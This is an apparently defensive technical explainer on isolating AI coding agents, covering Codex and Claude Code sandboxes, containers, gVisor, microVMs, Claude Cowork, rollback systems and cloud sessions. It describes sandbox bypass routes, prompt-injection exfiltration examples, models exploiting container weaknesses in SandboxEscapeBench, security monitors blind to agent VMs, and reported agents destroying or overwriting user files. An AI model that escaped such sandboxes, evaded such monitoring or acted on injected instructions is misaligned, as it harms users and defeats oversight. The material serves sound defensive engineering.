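OpenAI solved this by creating two Windows accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. Commands run under one of them, with the same double check on writes, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from the offline account. The main Codex program can't reliably start a restricted command under another account, so it first starts a helper under that account. The helper then drops its rights and launches the command.

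A separate account would normally keep an agent out of the user's private folders. But developers' tools and settings are often there, and OpenAI wanted Codex to read whatever the user can read, so the setup program gives the new accounts permission to read the user's profile folder. The final design protects files from changes and controls the network, but does little to keep files on the disk confidential.

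Codex's newer Windows sandbox also needs an administrator to approve its setup, which is a problem on office computers where employees don't have that right. Setup changes permissions on the real disk, which can be slow for a large project and makes the rules hard to adjust later. On a Mac, Codex can change the rules by generating a new profile. The first Windows version remains available as a fallback, with weaker network protection.

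Other products haven't gone this far. Claude Code has no sandbox when it runs directly on Windows, and neither does Zed, another code editor with an agent:

| | Codex | Claude Code | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes | No | Yes |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | Bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | Bubblewrap |
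| Windows through WSL2 | Same as Linux | Same as Linux | Supported |
| Windows directly | OpenAI's own design | None | None |

A write check like the one in Codex could have helped the developer who lost 48,000 files through Windows junctions, but only if the original files were outside the folder the agent was allowed to change. Windows applies the permissions of the file that a junction leads to.

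### Permission profiles and approval policies in Codex

A sandbox limits what a command can do. Codex has a separate setting for what happens when the agent tries to exceed those limits.

OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles for the first setting. With `:read-only`, commands can read files but not change them. With `:workspace`, they can also write to the project and to temporary folders. `:danger-full-access` removes the sandbox. Codex has no network access in its default workspace mode, though users can turn it on.

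The second setting is the approval policy. Under `untrusted`, Codex asks for approval before running any command that isn't on a list of known safe ones. Under `on-request`, it works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to act outside the sandbox. Under `never`, it doesn't ask.

The two settings are independent, so the risk of `never` depends on what the agent can access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* suggests combining it with read-only access for automated jobs where nobody is present to answer. If such a job tries to edit a file, the edit fails. If `never` is combined with full access, neither the kernel nor a person restrains the agent. OpenAI nicknames this combination `--yolo`. For a folder under version control, where Git can usually undo a bad edit, Codex recommends workspace access and `on-request`. For other folders, it recommends read-only access.

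Users can also send approval requests to a second model instead of answering them personally. That model reviews only actions that already need approval, not what a command does inside the sandbox, so it can't make up for a profile that allows too much.

The following configuration uses both settings:

```toml
default_permissions = "one-project"
approval_policy = "on-request"

[permissions.one-project]
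extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.one-project.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
```

This profile starts from the workspace profile, so commands can edit the project and use temporary folders but have no network access. The `:root` line blocks the rest of the disk, and the `:minimal` line makes an exception for system folders that common tools need. More specific rules override broader ones, so the project stays writable even though `:root` blocks the disk it is on. A command in this sandbox can't read the user's SSH keys or tax returns, but it can read passwords left in the project unless another line denies access to those files. If Codex asks to run a command outside the sandbox and the user agrees, the profile doesn't limit that command.

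Profiles are still in beta, and people who have used Codex for a while may find that theirs has no effect. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex normally follows that and ignores the new profile. A user could write the lines above, see no obvious problem, and be running under different rules.

### Around each command or around the whole agent

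Codex and Claude Code both put the sandbox around shell commands and leave the harness outside. This makes some sense, because the harness needs the user's login and a connection to the model, while a test script needs neither. But an agent can also open the user's files without a shell. A University of Vermont guide to Claude Code warns that a control on shell commands doesn't automatically cover the agent's built-in file tools, or vice versa.

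For example, a user can tell Claude Code's sandbox to block reads of `~/.ssh`, which makes `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` fail. But the built-in Read tool runs inside the harness, so it can still open the same key unless a separate permission rule forbids it. Similarly, the list of allowed websites applies to a command like `curl`, which downloads web pages, but not to the built-in tool for fetching them.

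The built-in tools do narrow, predictable things, and the harness checks each call against its permission rules. Hooks and local MCP servers are riskier because they are separate programs, sometimes from third parties, that run with the user's full access. The harness can refuse to call an MCP server, but the sandbox doesn't control what the server does once it is running. When Claude operates the screen and opens applications, it also works outside the sandbox, on the user's real desktop.

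The alternative is to run the whole agent in one sandbox. Anthropic publishes its sandbox code as a separate program, the sandbox runtime, which is still a research preview. It also uses Seatbelt or Bubblewrap, and a user can start Claude Code inside it by typing `srt claude`. The same policy then applies to the harness, file tools, hooks and MCP servers. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that the per-command sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended work. Anyone who turns off Claude Code's permission prompts should use the runtime, a container or a virtual machine.

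With a single sandbox, the user has to let the harness connect to Anthropic's servers and write to its settings folder, because it can't work otherwise. Every test script in the sandbox then gets the same access. The per-command sandbox can be stricter with scripts because it doesn't have to accommodate the harness.

Users can get both benefits by running the per-command sandbox inside a container or virtual machine. Putting one Seatbelt sandbox inside another is less promising, because a developer in the Apple forum thread found that the children of a sandboxed process couldn't start sandboxes of their own.

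### The 84% fall in permission prompts

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the Claude Code sandbox, reports that Anthropic employees saw 84% fewer permission prompts when using the sandbox.

That saves a lot of time and irritation, and it probably reduces approval fatigue. But the evidence is limited, because Anthropic doesn't report how many employees it counted, over what period, or what they were working on. Its staff may also not be typical, since people who build an agent probably know better than most how to configure it.

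The figure also measures interruptions, not harm. Turning off every prompt would reduce interruptions by 100% and make users less safe. Judging whether the sandbox is a good replacement for the missing 84 prompts would require a count of the harmful actions that got through before and after it was introduced. Anthropic says the sandbox reduces prompts "safely" but gives no such count. The argument for safety is reasonable, but it rests on the sandbox's design rather than on measured harm.

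A larger share of the remaining 16 prompts should concern commands that would reach outside the sandbox, which deserve attention. Anthropic didn't report whether employees read these prompts more carefully.

### Files that commands can still read

In the same announcement, Anthropic promised that a compromised Claude Code couldn't steal a user's SSH keys, but its current documentation describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary". By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the entire disk, including files that contain keys, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect. Codex's default mode is similar.

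Vendors do this because compilers and package managers read libraries and settings from all over the disk, and a sandbox that blocked those reads would break ordinary work. Only the network restrictions then keep a stolen key from reaching an attacker, and they don't stop it from reaching the model's vendor.

In Anthropic's exercise with the Amazon keys, this sandbox would by default have let the agent read the key file. Claude Code would then have asked whether to allow the upload to an unfamiliar web address. That is a better question than whether to run a setup script, but the employee had agreed to run the script and might have approved the address too.

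Network restrictions can also have bugs. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes one that an outside developer reported. If a policy listed no allowed websites, which is the strictest setting, the runtime didn't properly enforce the network limits, so a command could have connected to the internet. Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug.

A user can also close the gap by blocking reads. The Codex configuration above does this for commands. Claude Code can block reads outside the working folders and remove chosen keys from the environment variables that commands receive. Users have to turn these protections on themselves and deal with whatever stops working.

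### When the sandbox doesn't start

Outside users and developers have reported failures in more than one of these sandboxes, including the network bug and cases where the sandbox doesn't run at all.

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs Bubblewrap and a second small program. If either is missing, or the system isn't supported, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Even with both programs installed, the sandbox may not work on Ubuntu 24.04, a popular version of Linux, because it blocks a kernel feature that Bubblewrap needs until an administrator adds an exception. Without the sandbox, Claude Code should return to its usual permission prompts, which give the user some protection but don't limit what a command can reach once it runs. Companies can set `failIfUnavailable` to prevent Claude Code from starting when the sandbox is unavailable.

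When its sandbox is unavailable, Cursor also falls back to approving commands from a list. In *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*, a thread on Cursor's forum, Mac users reported this fallback in the command-line version, while the sandbox seemed to work in the editor. One user was on a release from February 2026. Codex is stricter in at least some cases. On macOS, it refuses to run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy.

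A working sandbox also lets some commands run outside it by design. If the restrictions make a command fail, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. Normally the user has to approve this, but a rule the user wrote earlier can approve it without a prompt. For example, a user who allowed every `curl` command to avoid prompts about downloads has also allowed `curl` to run outside the sandbox after such a failure. Users can disable these retries or add a separate "ask" rule to force a prompt.

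Some tools, such as Docker, can't run in the sandbox, so Claude Code lets users list commands that should always run outside it. Listing all Docker commands exempts everything Docker can do, so Anthropic recommends a narrower entry, such as `docker compose` alone. Even then, Claude can edit the project file that sets what `docker compose` does and then run the command with the user's full access.

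### Changes that take effect later

A sandbox limits what a command does while it runs. If the command can leave instructions for a program outside the sandbox, those instructions may run later without those limits.

An agent's own settings are the most direct example. Claude Code's project settings can define hooks, which run outside the sandbox. If a sandboxed command could add a hook to the settings file, that hook would run the next time the user opened the project. Git also has hooks, which are scripts in the `.git` folder that run on events such as a commit.

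The vendors therefore protect some files inside the folder that the agent can otherwise change. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, along with its own settings in `.codex` and `.agents`. Zed won't let an agent even request write access to `.git`. Claude Code protects its settings, the Git hooks and the Git configuration, but leaves the rest of `.git` writable. The agent can then commit from inside the sandbox, but the list of protected files is longer and more complicated.

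Lists of protected files are difficult to complete. On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox runtime builds its list at startup, so it doesn't protect the hooks in a project that the agent downloads later in the session. Claude Code also loads settings from some paths that the runtime leaves writable, and users have to block those themselves. Anthropic advises people to review the writable folders after an unattended run.

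A list of files the agent may not change can't cover the project's ordinary code, because the agent's job is to change that code. Even in a sandbox that works perfectly, the agent can add a harmful line to a build script. The line does little damage while the agent tests it inside the sandbox, but when the developer later runs the script in a normal terminal, the script runs with all the rights of the developer's account.

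## Containers and virtual machines around an agent

The built-in sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code, which rely on tools such as Seatbelt and Bubblewrap, run an agent's commands on the user's own system with fewer permissions. A container or virtual machine runs those commands in a separate system with its own files and programs. How hard it is to break out depends largely on whether that system also has its own kernel.

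### What it means to share a kernel

The kernel controls the computer's hardware, so a program has to make a system call to open a file or send data over the network. The kernel then checks whether the program is allowed to do so.

Those checks depend on the kernel's code being correct. Linux accepts several hundred kinds of system call, and researchers regularly find bugs in how it handles them. In the worst case, a program can use a bug to make the kernel run the program's own instructions. File permissions then no longer protect anything on the machine, because the kernel was enforcing them.

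An ordinary container uses the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which presents a sandbox for agents, points out that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel, which runs on partly simulated hardware. A program that takes over the guest kernel controls the virtual machine but still has to escape it to reach the host.

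### Ordinary containers

Docker and similar tools build containers from features of the Linux kernel. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of files, networks and other processes, and control groups cap how much memory and processor time it can use. An agent in a container normally can't open the user's SSH key, because the file isn't in its view. But when the agent opens a file it can see, the system call goes to the host's kernel.

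A single kernel vulnerability is enough to escape a container, according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a guide to securing agents on Kubernetes, which is widely used to run containers. An intruder can also exploit bugs in the software that sets up the container. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes one in runc, a program that starts containers. The program left open a reference to a folder on the host, and a specially made container could follow it to the host's files. The developers have since fixed the bug.

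Configuration mistakes may be easier to exploit than bugs. For example, a container offers little protection if it can send commands to the host's Docker program. Rashidi also discusses SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests in which capable models were able to find and exploit known weaknesses that researchers had put into containers. The tests show that a badly configured container is a poor defence against a current model, but they don't show that a model can escape a well-maintained one.

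Containers have few compatibility problems because programs inside them use the real Linux kernel, but those programs can still run slower. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a lighter alternative, tested Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, with 50 clients sending small requests at once. In Docker, Redis handled about 76% as many requests per second as it did directly on the machine, and its slowest requests took about three times as long. That test puts a heavy load on the network connection, so an agent that mostly edits and compiles code would probably slow down much less.

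On a Mac, Linux containers can't use the Mac's kernel, so tools such as Docker Desktop run them inside a Linux virtual machine. An intruder who escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, though the virtual machine may have access to some of the user's folders.

### Containers with gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements much of Linux. Bogomolov (2023), in *Releasing Systrap*, explains that when a program in the container makes a system call to read a file, the call goes to gVisor's version of that function. The Sentry does the work itself where it can, and makes a limited set of calls to the host's kernel where it can't.

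An intruder therefore has to break the Sentry and then find a bug in the host's kernel that the remaining calls can reach. gVisor's *Production guide* says that this protects against most Linux vulnerabilities. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) still rates gVisor's isolation below that of a virtual machine, because the host's kernel handles some of the calls. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service.

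The extra layer slows down some kinds of work more than others. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare company's agents, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20 to 40% slower. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay. A coding agent that runs a large test suite reads many more files and could lose more time.

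Tuning can reduce the overhead. gVisor (2021) reported that at Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, 70% of applications had less than 1% overhead and another 25% had less than 3%. The charts in gVisor's *Performance Guide* are less useful today. A gVisor developer explained in the mailing-list thread *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (Junior, 2026) that the charts were about six years old and predated a much faster way of intercepting system calls.

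A program may also fail in gVisor because it depends on some detail of Linux that gVisor doesn't reproduce. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, ran 74,379 coding tasks both in ordinary containers and in gVisor. At first, 85.18% passed in gVisor and 86.78% in ordinary containers. After the team fixed the problems it found, gVisor's pass rate rose to 86.91%. The slight lead is probably noise, but the results suggest that gVisor now runs typical coding projects about as well as ordinary containers do.

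Some of those problems would have been hard to spot without the comparison. For example, a bug in gVisor made tmux, a program that manages terminal sessions, use 96.6% of a processor core while idle. Tencent measured the final result on the same tasks it had used to find the bugs, so a project with unusual software could still run into other bugs.

### MicroVMs and full virtual machines

A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the simulated hardware left out. Firecracker, which Amazon uses to run customers' code, provides only a few simulated devices and starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds. *Tracekit Box* chose Firecracker as what it considered the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job its own machine. Kata Containers runs an ordinary container inside a lightweight virtual machine, so companies can keep most of their existing container tools.

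An intruder with full administrator's rights inside a microVM controls only the guest. To reach the host, they have to find a flaw in the program that runs the virtual machine, in the host features that program relies on, or in the processor. A microVM simulates few devices, so there is less code to attack.

A microVM runs a real Linux kernel, so it usually has fewer compatibility problems than gVisor. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sandboxes used to train and test an AI model. The team started with gVisor alone and later moved some sandboxes to Kata because Kata behaved more like ordinary Linux. Tan and colleagues, however, chose gVisor partly because it runs inside an ordinary rented virtual machine. They say microVMs need a whole physical server, which costs more.

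A full virtual machine simulates a more complete computer than a microVM does. It can run a graphical desktop or a different operating system, so it is the most compatible choice for an agent that needs desktop applications. It provides the same kind of boundary as a microVM, but its extra simulated devices give an intruder more code to attack. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) reports that full virtual machines also use more memory and often take tens of seconds to start. The slow start matters little to someone who starts one in the morning and leaves it running. Nine of the 26 current sandbox users in Prasakis's survey used a full virtual machine.

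The agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. *Airlock* (2026) ran OpenClaw in a confidential virtual machine, which protects its memory from the host, and found that model calls took more than 70% of the total time. If the virtual machine made everything else 10% slower, the whole task would take less than 3% longer.

The usual ranking of isolation designs, from ordinary containers up to virtual machines, is based mostly on how the designs work. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' environments and found that researchers almost never compare these designs on a shared benchmark. The code around the barrier can also be weaker than the barrier itself. In Anthropic's products, gVisor and the software that runs virtual machines have been dependable, but a network filter the company built itself has failed.

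### How Claude Cowork uses a virtual machine

For Claude Cowork, Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on the user's judgement. The first version ran the whole agent in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer, using the virtualisation software that comes with macOS or Windows.

The user picks a workspace folder, and Cowork mounts it in the virtual machine, along with a `.claude` folder. Mounting makes a folder on the user's disk available inside the virtual machine without copying it, so if Claude changes a report in the workspace, the report on the user's disk changes too. Claude's code can't access the rest of the disk.

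Cowork offers three mount modes. In read-only mode, Claude can read files but not change them, which suits a folder of invoices that it only needs to summarise. Read-write mode also lets it create, change and delete files. The third mode lets it read and write but not delete, so it can add files to an archive but not remove any. Data can still be lost in this mode, because an agent that can write to a file can usually overwrite its contents.

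Links complicate mounting because a link inside the workspace may lead to a folder elsewhere on the disk. Claude Code deleted a developer's files through Windows junctions, which work in much the same way. If Cowork checked only the link's own location, it would approve the link and then follow it out of the workspace. Anthropic therefore advises developers to find out where a link leads before checking whether the agent may go there. Companies can also restrict which folders their employees may mount.

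The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, where the operating system stores passwords and keys. The virtual machine gets a token that has fewer rights and lasts for one session, and Anthropic can revoke it without logging the user out. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine can steal that token but not the user's main login.

### Why the agent loop and MCP servers moved out

In the first version of Cowork, the harness ran inside the virtual machine with everything else. This was stricter than Claude Code, whose harness sits outside the sandbox and can run a command unsandboxed. A persuasive malicious prompt or a tired user might get Claude Code to do so. The first Cowork had no program outside the virtual machine that could make such an exception.

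But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, and Claude couldn't help the user fix it. Anthropic moved the harness onto the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. Claude can now respond and help find the fault even if it has crashed.

Anthropic says the change had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks Claude's code can reach. That seems right for the code, but the harness is now an ordinary program on the user's computer. Claude Code once had flaws that let a stranger's project run commands before the user agreed to trust it. A similar flaw in Cowork's first design would have affected only the virtual machine and the mounted folders, but in the current design it could affect the user's whole account.

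Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, where they had been hard to audit and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated. Some couldn't work there at all, because they had to connect to a database or another program on the host. Anthropic now treats local MCP servers like any other software a user installs, and company administrators decide which ones to allow.

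This change probably matters more for security. If a user adds a local MCP server that can search the whole disk, Claude can request a file outside the workspace through it without involving the virtual machine. With several such servers, Claude could do much more damage than the mounted folder suggests.

### Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel

Programmers can also put a coding agent in a microVM on their own computer. Docker Sandboxes is a free, closed-source product for this. SideKernel, Prasakis's own system for Macs, so far supports only Claude Code.

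With SideKernel, the user opens a project folder in the terminal and types `sidekernel`. The program starts a new microVM and mounts that folder. Claude Code is already installed inside, with the user's skills and plugins copied in. A proxy on the host adds the user's Claude login to requests sent to Anthropic, so the login normally stays outside the sandbox. Claude can run a command to request a file from elsewhere on the Mac, and the user approves or refuses in a window outside the sandbox.

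Some of these conveniences weaken the isolation. When a program in the sandbox starts listening for connections, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the Mac's localhost, so a developer can open a test website without any setup. Prasakis accepts that a malicious agent could offer a harmful service in the same way. Users can also type `save` inside the sandbox to keep installed programs and settings for later sessions, but this would also keep any of those programs that an agent has tampered with.

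Docker Sandboxes gives the user more choice about files. Docker's documentation says a local sandbox can mount folders from the host or work on a private Git clone, a separate copy of the project with its history. The sandbox has its own store for secrets and its own network rules. The agent can run Docker inside it, with some limitations, whereas Claude Code's built-in sandbox has to exempt Docker commands from sandboxing. But users can connect the Docker sandbox to the host's graphics card or USB devices, which adds points of contact with the host.

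Prasakis compared five local microVM sandboxes on 23 yes-or-no tests, based on what users in his survey had found difficult:

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Setup (9 tests) | Total (23 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

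SideKernel did better on file sharing because it was the only one that let users copy text and images between the Mac and a Claude session. Docker Sandboxes did better on networking because it lists the websites a sandbox has contacted and lets the user approve individual ones. SideKernel only has an on/off switch for all internet access except the connection to Claude.

The scores are weak evidence of how well the sandboxes would stop an attack. Each test checks only whether a feature exists, and pasting an image counts as much as blocking the internet. Prasakis also designed the tests and scored his own product. Nobody has done a formal security review of SideKernel, so the main reason to think it is safe is that microVMs are a strong design. For everyday use on a Mac, Docker Sandboxes looks like the safer choice for now, because it has finer network controls and a company maintaining it.

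### Isolating each tool or the whole agent

IronClaw and NemoClaw, the two more secure relatives of OpenClaw, place the isolation boundary differently. IronClaw isolates individual tools by running them as WebAssembly, a program format in which code can use only the functions that the surrounding program provides. A tool can access the workspace and approved web addresses. However, tools provided through an MCP server don't run in this sandbox.

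Nvidia's NemoClaw puts all of OpenClaw in a container. The agent can't change its own configuration or the system's programs, and a gateway filters its network traffic. Anything the agent installs later is also inside the container, so NemoClaw's developers don't have to adapt each tool.

Pirch and colleagues tested 16 attacks on IronClaw and NemoClaw. Each product stopped five of them. The other 11 succeeded against NemoClaw, while seven succeeded against IronClaw and four couldn't be carried out on it at all.

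IronClaw and NemoClaw stopped different sets of attacks, though both kept attackers from rewriting the agent's code, reading its environment variables and stealing its stored credentials. IronClaw also kept its system prompt secret and blocked commands that a malicious skill tried to add to a tool call. NemoClaw protected its settings and blocked requests for arbitrary web pages. IronClaw fetched such pages despite its list of approved addresses, perhaps because the list covers only its sandboxed tools.

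NemoClaw's container did not isolate its contents from one another, so a malicious skill could read another skill's private log and write false information into the agent's memory. A container around the whole agent protects the host, but someone who installs skills from strangers also needs boundaries between the skills. A design could put each tool in its own sandbox and the whole agent in a container or microVM.

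### The mounted folder stays exposed

The agent can use the files the user has mounted, however strong the virtual machine is. Prasakis lists this among SideKernel's accepted risks, noting that the agent "may read, edit or destroy anything in the mounted directory". An attacker who only wants those files doesn't need to escape the virtual machine. In one case reported by someone outside Anthropic, Claude Cowork sent files from its workspace to an attacker through an approved web address while the virtual machine worked as designed.

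For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 207 of them, the agent had caused harm or someone had demonstrated a working attack. Of these, 42% involved files outside the project, such as system files, personal documents and secrets. A virtual machine with only the project mounted could have prevented many of those cases, but it would have done little for the other 58%.

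Overwriting was slightly more common than deletion, at 44% against 39%. Agents replaced working code with placeholders, emptied files, or filled them with invented data. A mount that only forbids deletion would not have prevented these overwrites. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% described at least some permanent loss. The true share is probably lower, because people are more likely to write publicly about a permanent loss than about a file they quickly restored.

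Users can reduce the exposure by mounting a smaller folder, making it read-only, or giving the agent a separate clone. Each option has a drawback. For example, an agent can't fix code in a read-only folder, and somebody has to review the changes it makes in a clone and merge them into the original.

### Snapshots and rollback

A snapshot records the state of an environment so that someone can restore it later. It can keep an agent's damage from lasting, but it doesn't prevent the damage.

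Restoring an agent's environment properly means restoring its running programs as well as its files. Otherwise, a program may still be working from a file that no longer exists. Most systems save a full virtual machine, which can take a second or more. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average step in its test tasks changed only about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of the file data.

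DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes. When it takes a snapshot, it makes the current layer of files read-only and puts an empty layer on top for new changes. It also makes a frozen copy of the running program, which at first shares its memory with the original. To roll back, DeltaBox switches to the old set of layers and starts a new copy of the frozen program. A snapshot can finish while the agent is waiting for the model.

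The team compared the average time for each operation with several alternatives:

| Method | Taking a snapshot | Rolling back |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| Firecracker's own incremental snapshots | 647.9 ms | 2,568 ms |
| Copying the files and repeating the commands | 313.2 ms | 14,221 ms |

Dong and colleagues ran these tests on a 96-core server, using bug-fixing tasks in which the agent tried several approaches and often went back to an earlier point. Each run needed about 26 snapshots and 28 rollbacks, which took up more than 40% of the total time with E2B or CubeSandbox and 1 to 2% with DeltaBox. A one-second wait would matter little to someone who only wants one restore point before a risky command.

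DeltaBox is faster partly because it restores only the agent's program and the files in the task's project folder. It runs in a Firecracker microVM but doesn't restore the guest's kernel or files elsewhere in the virtual machine. The rollback software also runs inside the guest, so an agent that gained full control there could presumably interfere with it. A snapshot of the entire virtual machine, taken from the host, is slower but better suited to cleaning up after an attack.

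Yan's system borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes either all take effect or none do. It runs harmless commands such as `ls` directly and blocks known dangerous ones. Before running any other command, it copies the project folder, and it restores the copy if the command ends with an error.

In the tests, it blocked all 20 dangerous commands and restored the folder after all 20 failures. The conditions were easy. The project was 250 MB, and the model had about 26 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so it was unlikely to find a way around a block. Lists of banned commands do much worse against a determined attacker. Rashidi describes an automated test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which 69% to 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the kind of bypass.

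A more basic weakness is that the system treats any command that finishes without an error as a success, and then discards the backup. It would do this even if a script had deleted the wrong folder. The delay is also larger than Yan's reported overhead of 14.5% suggests. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the system and 6.51 seconds with it, about 39% longer.

YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, is better at handling commands that run successfully but do damage. It holds back all of the agent's changes until the user accepts them, and after each command it shows the agent which files changed. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with a hidden destructive side effect. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS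 and needed less input from the user. The final review still depends on the user reading the changes, but reviewing actual changes once is easier than answering hundreds of prompts about commands.

Users should also check that a snapshot includes the files they care about. For example, when Docker Sandboxes copies a local sandbox to the cloud, its snapshot leaves out folders mounted from the host. Restoring that snapshot would bring back the sandbox's installed programs but not a project stored in those folders, so the project needs its own backup. Neither rollback nor Claude Code's own file snapshots can reverse anything that has left the environment, such as an email or a stolen key.

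### What security software can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers. It monitors which programs start, which files they open and where they connect, and it can raise an alarm or stop a program that looks malicious. When an agent runs commands directly on a laptop, this software can detect them like any other commands.

A company's security software can't monitor what happens inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. The whole virtual machine appears as a single process, whether Claude is sorting invoices or running malware from a malicious document. Companies' security teams asked about this when they evaluated Cowork, and some have to monitor every computer to meet their own compliance rules.

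Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs from Cowork afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. Logs can help a company work out what happened, but the agent may have finished by the time someone reads them. A company could put monitoring software inside the guest, though an intruder with administrator's rights there might be able to switch it off.

Other local sandboxes have the same problem to different degrees. SideKernel currently has no built-in logging of what the agent does, while Docker Sandboxes shows which websites the agent contacted. A company that needs to see what the agent does may prefer an operating-system sandbox. It is a weaker barrier, but it leaves the agent's commands visible to software the company already uses.

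## Cloud sessions that start from a copy of the project

In a cloud session, the agent works on a copy of the project in the vendor's data centre. The user's real project folder isn't mounted there, as it usually is in a virtual machine on the user's computer. At the end of the session, the user gets the proposed changes and decides whether to add them to the original.

Most of these products work with projects on GitHub, where programmers usually make changes on a branch, a separate line of work within the project. They then open a pull request, a request for other developers to review the branch and merge it into the main version. Cloud agents deliver their work the same way.

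### A Codex task from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks Codex cloud, the hosted version of OpenAI's coding agent, to fix a bug in an online shop's checkout page. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex first starts a container with common programming languages and tools. It then copies in the shop's repository (the project's files and their history) at the branch the developer chose.

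The shop's code won't run yet, because it depends on packages that other people wrote. Codex can install these automatically if the project uses a common package manager such as npm or pip. For anything more complicated, the developer writes a setup script.

The agent then runs commands in a loop, editing code and running tests as it would on a laptop. Its only tools are the terminal and any command-line programs the developer has provided. When the agent finishes, Codex shows the developer an answer and a diff (a line-by-line list of changes). The developer can ask for more work or open a pull request.

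Codex saves a container's state after setup and reuses it for up to 12 hours, rather than building every container from scratch. The agent starts work only after the state is saved, so its edits in one task shouldn't turn up in the next, but anything the setup script installed will. On OpenAI's business plans, everyone with access to an environment shares the saved state, so a malicious package installed during setup could also run in colleagues' tasks.

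### Setup with secrets, then work without them

Codex cloud gives the container more access during setup than while the agent works. During setup, the container has full internet access and any secrets the developer has stored for it, such as a password to download a private package the shop might use. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and by default the agent works offline.

This order limits what prompt injection can do. If a hidden comment in the project tells the agent to send the password to an attacker, the agent can't, because the container no longer has the password or a connection to send it over.

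The protection depends on where developers put their keys. Codex also has ordinary environment variables, which last for the whole task, so a developer who stores a key in one exposes it to the agent. A setup script can also save a password to a file, and Codex probably wouldn't delete it. OpenAI suggests adding variables to `~/.bashrc` if they need to outlast the setup script, but that file would be a bad place for a secret.

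Removing the secrets also doesn't protect against malicious packages. Many packages can run code while they install, when the container has both the secrets and an open connection, so a malicious package could send the secrets out without having to trick a model.

Developers can also turn on internet access for the agent. When OpenAI introduced that option in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "complex tradeoffs" in a post quoted in Willison's *Codex agent internet access*. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example of the risk. A developer asks Codex to fix a reported bug, and the report includes instructions to run a command that supposedly reproduces it. The command actually sends information about the project's latest change to a stranger's server.

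With the connection off, that upload would fail. But an offline agent also can't download a package it turns out to need halfway through a task. The developer has to anticipate which packages the agent will need and install them in the setup script, or allow some network access and accept some of the risk.

### Cloud sessions in Claude Code

Claude Code's cloud sessions follow much the same steps, but each one gets a new virtual machine. Anthropic's *Cloud environments* lists the machine's approximate limits as four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk space. The machine runs the setup script with administrator rights before Claude Code starts. If setup takes less than about five minutes, Anthropic saves the disk and reuses it for new sessions for about a week. Packages that Claude installs later in a session don't carry over to other sessions.

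By default, Claude can reach only approved websites while it works. These include the main package registries, so it can install a missing package during the task. Users can turn this access off, but Claude Code still has to communicate with Anthropic, and Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* warns that data may leave the machine that way.

Claude Code also handles keys differently. It sets environment variables after the setup script has run, so the agent can read them but the script can't. For keys that the agent should use without seeing, Anthropic offers "network secrets", which a proxy adds to requests after they leave the virtual machine. This lets Claude use the service a secret unlocks, whereas a Codex agent has no access to stored secrets. An attacker who tricked Claude couldn't copy the key but might be able to misuse the service.

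When the work is done, Claude pushes it to a branch on GitHub, and the user can open a pull request. The virtual machine pauses after a few minutes without activity, and Anthropic may later reclaim it. If the user returns after that, the conversation continues on a new machine, but any commands still running are lost. Reclaiming the machine doesn't delete the session or its data, but the user can permanently delete both.

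### Code execution in claude.ai

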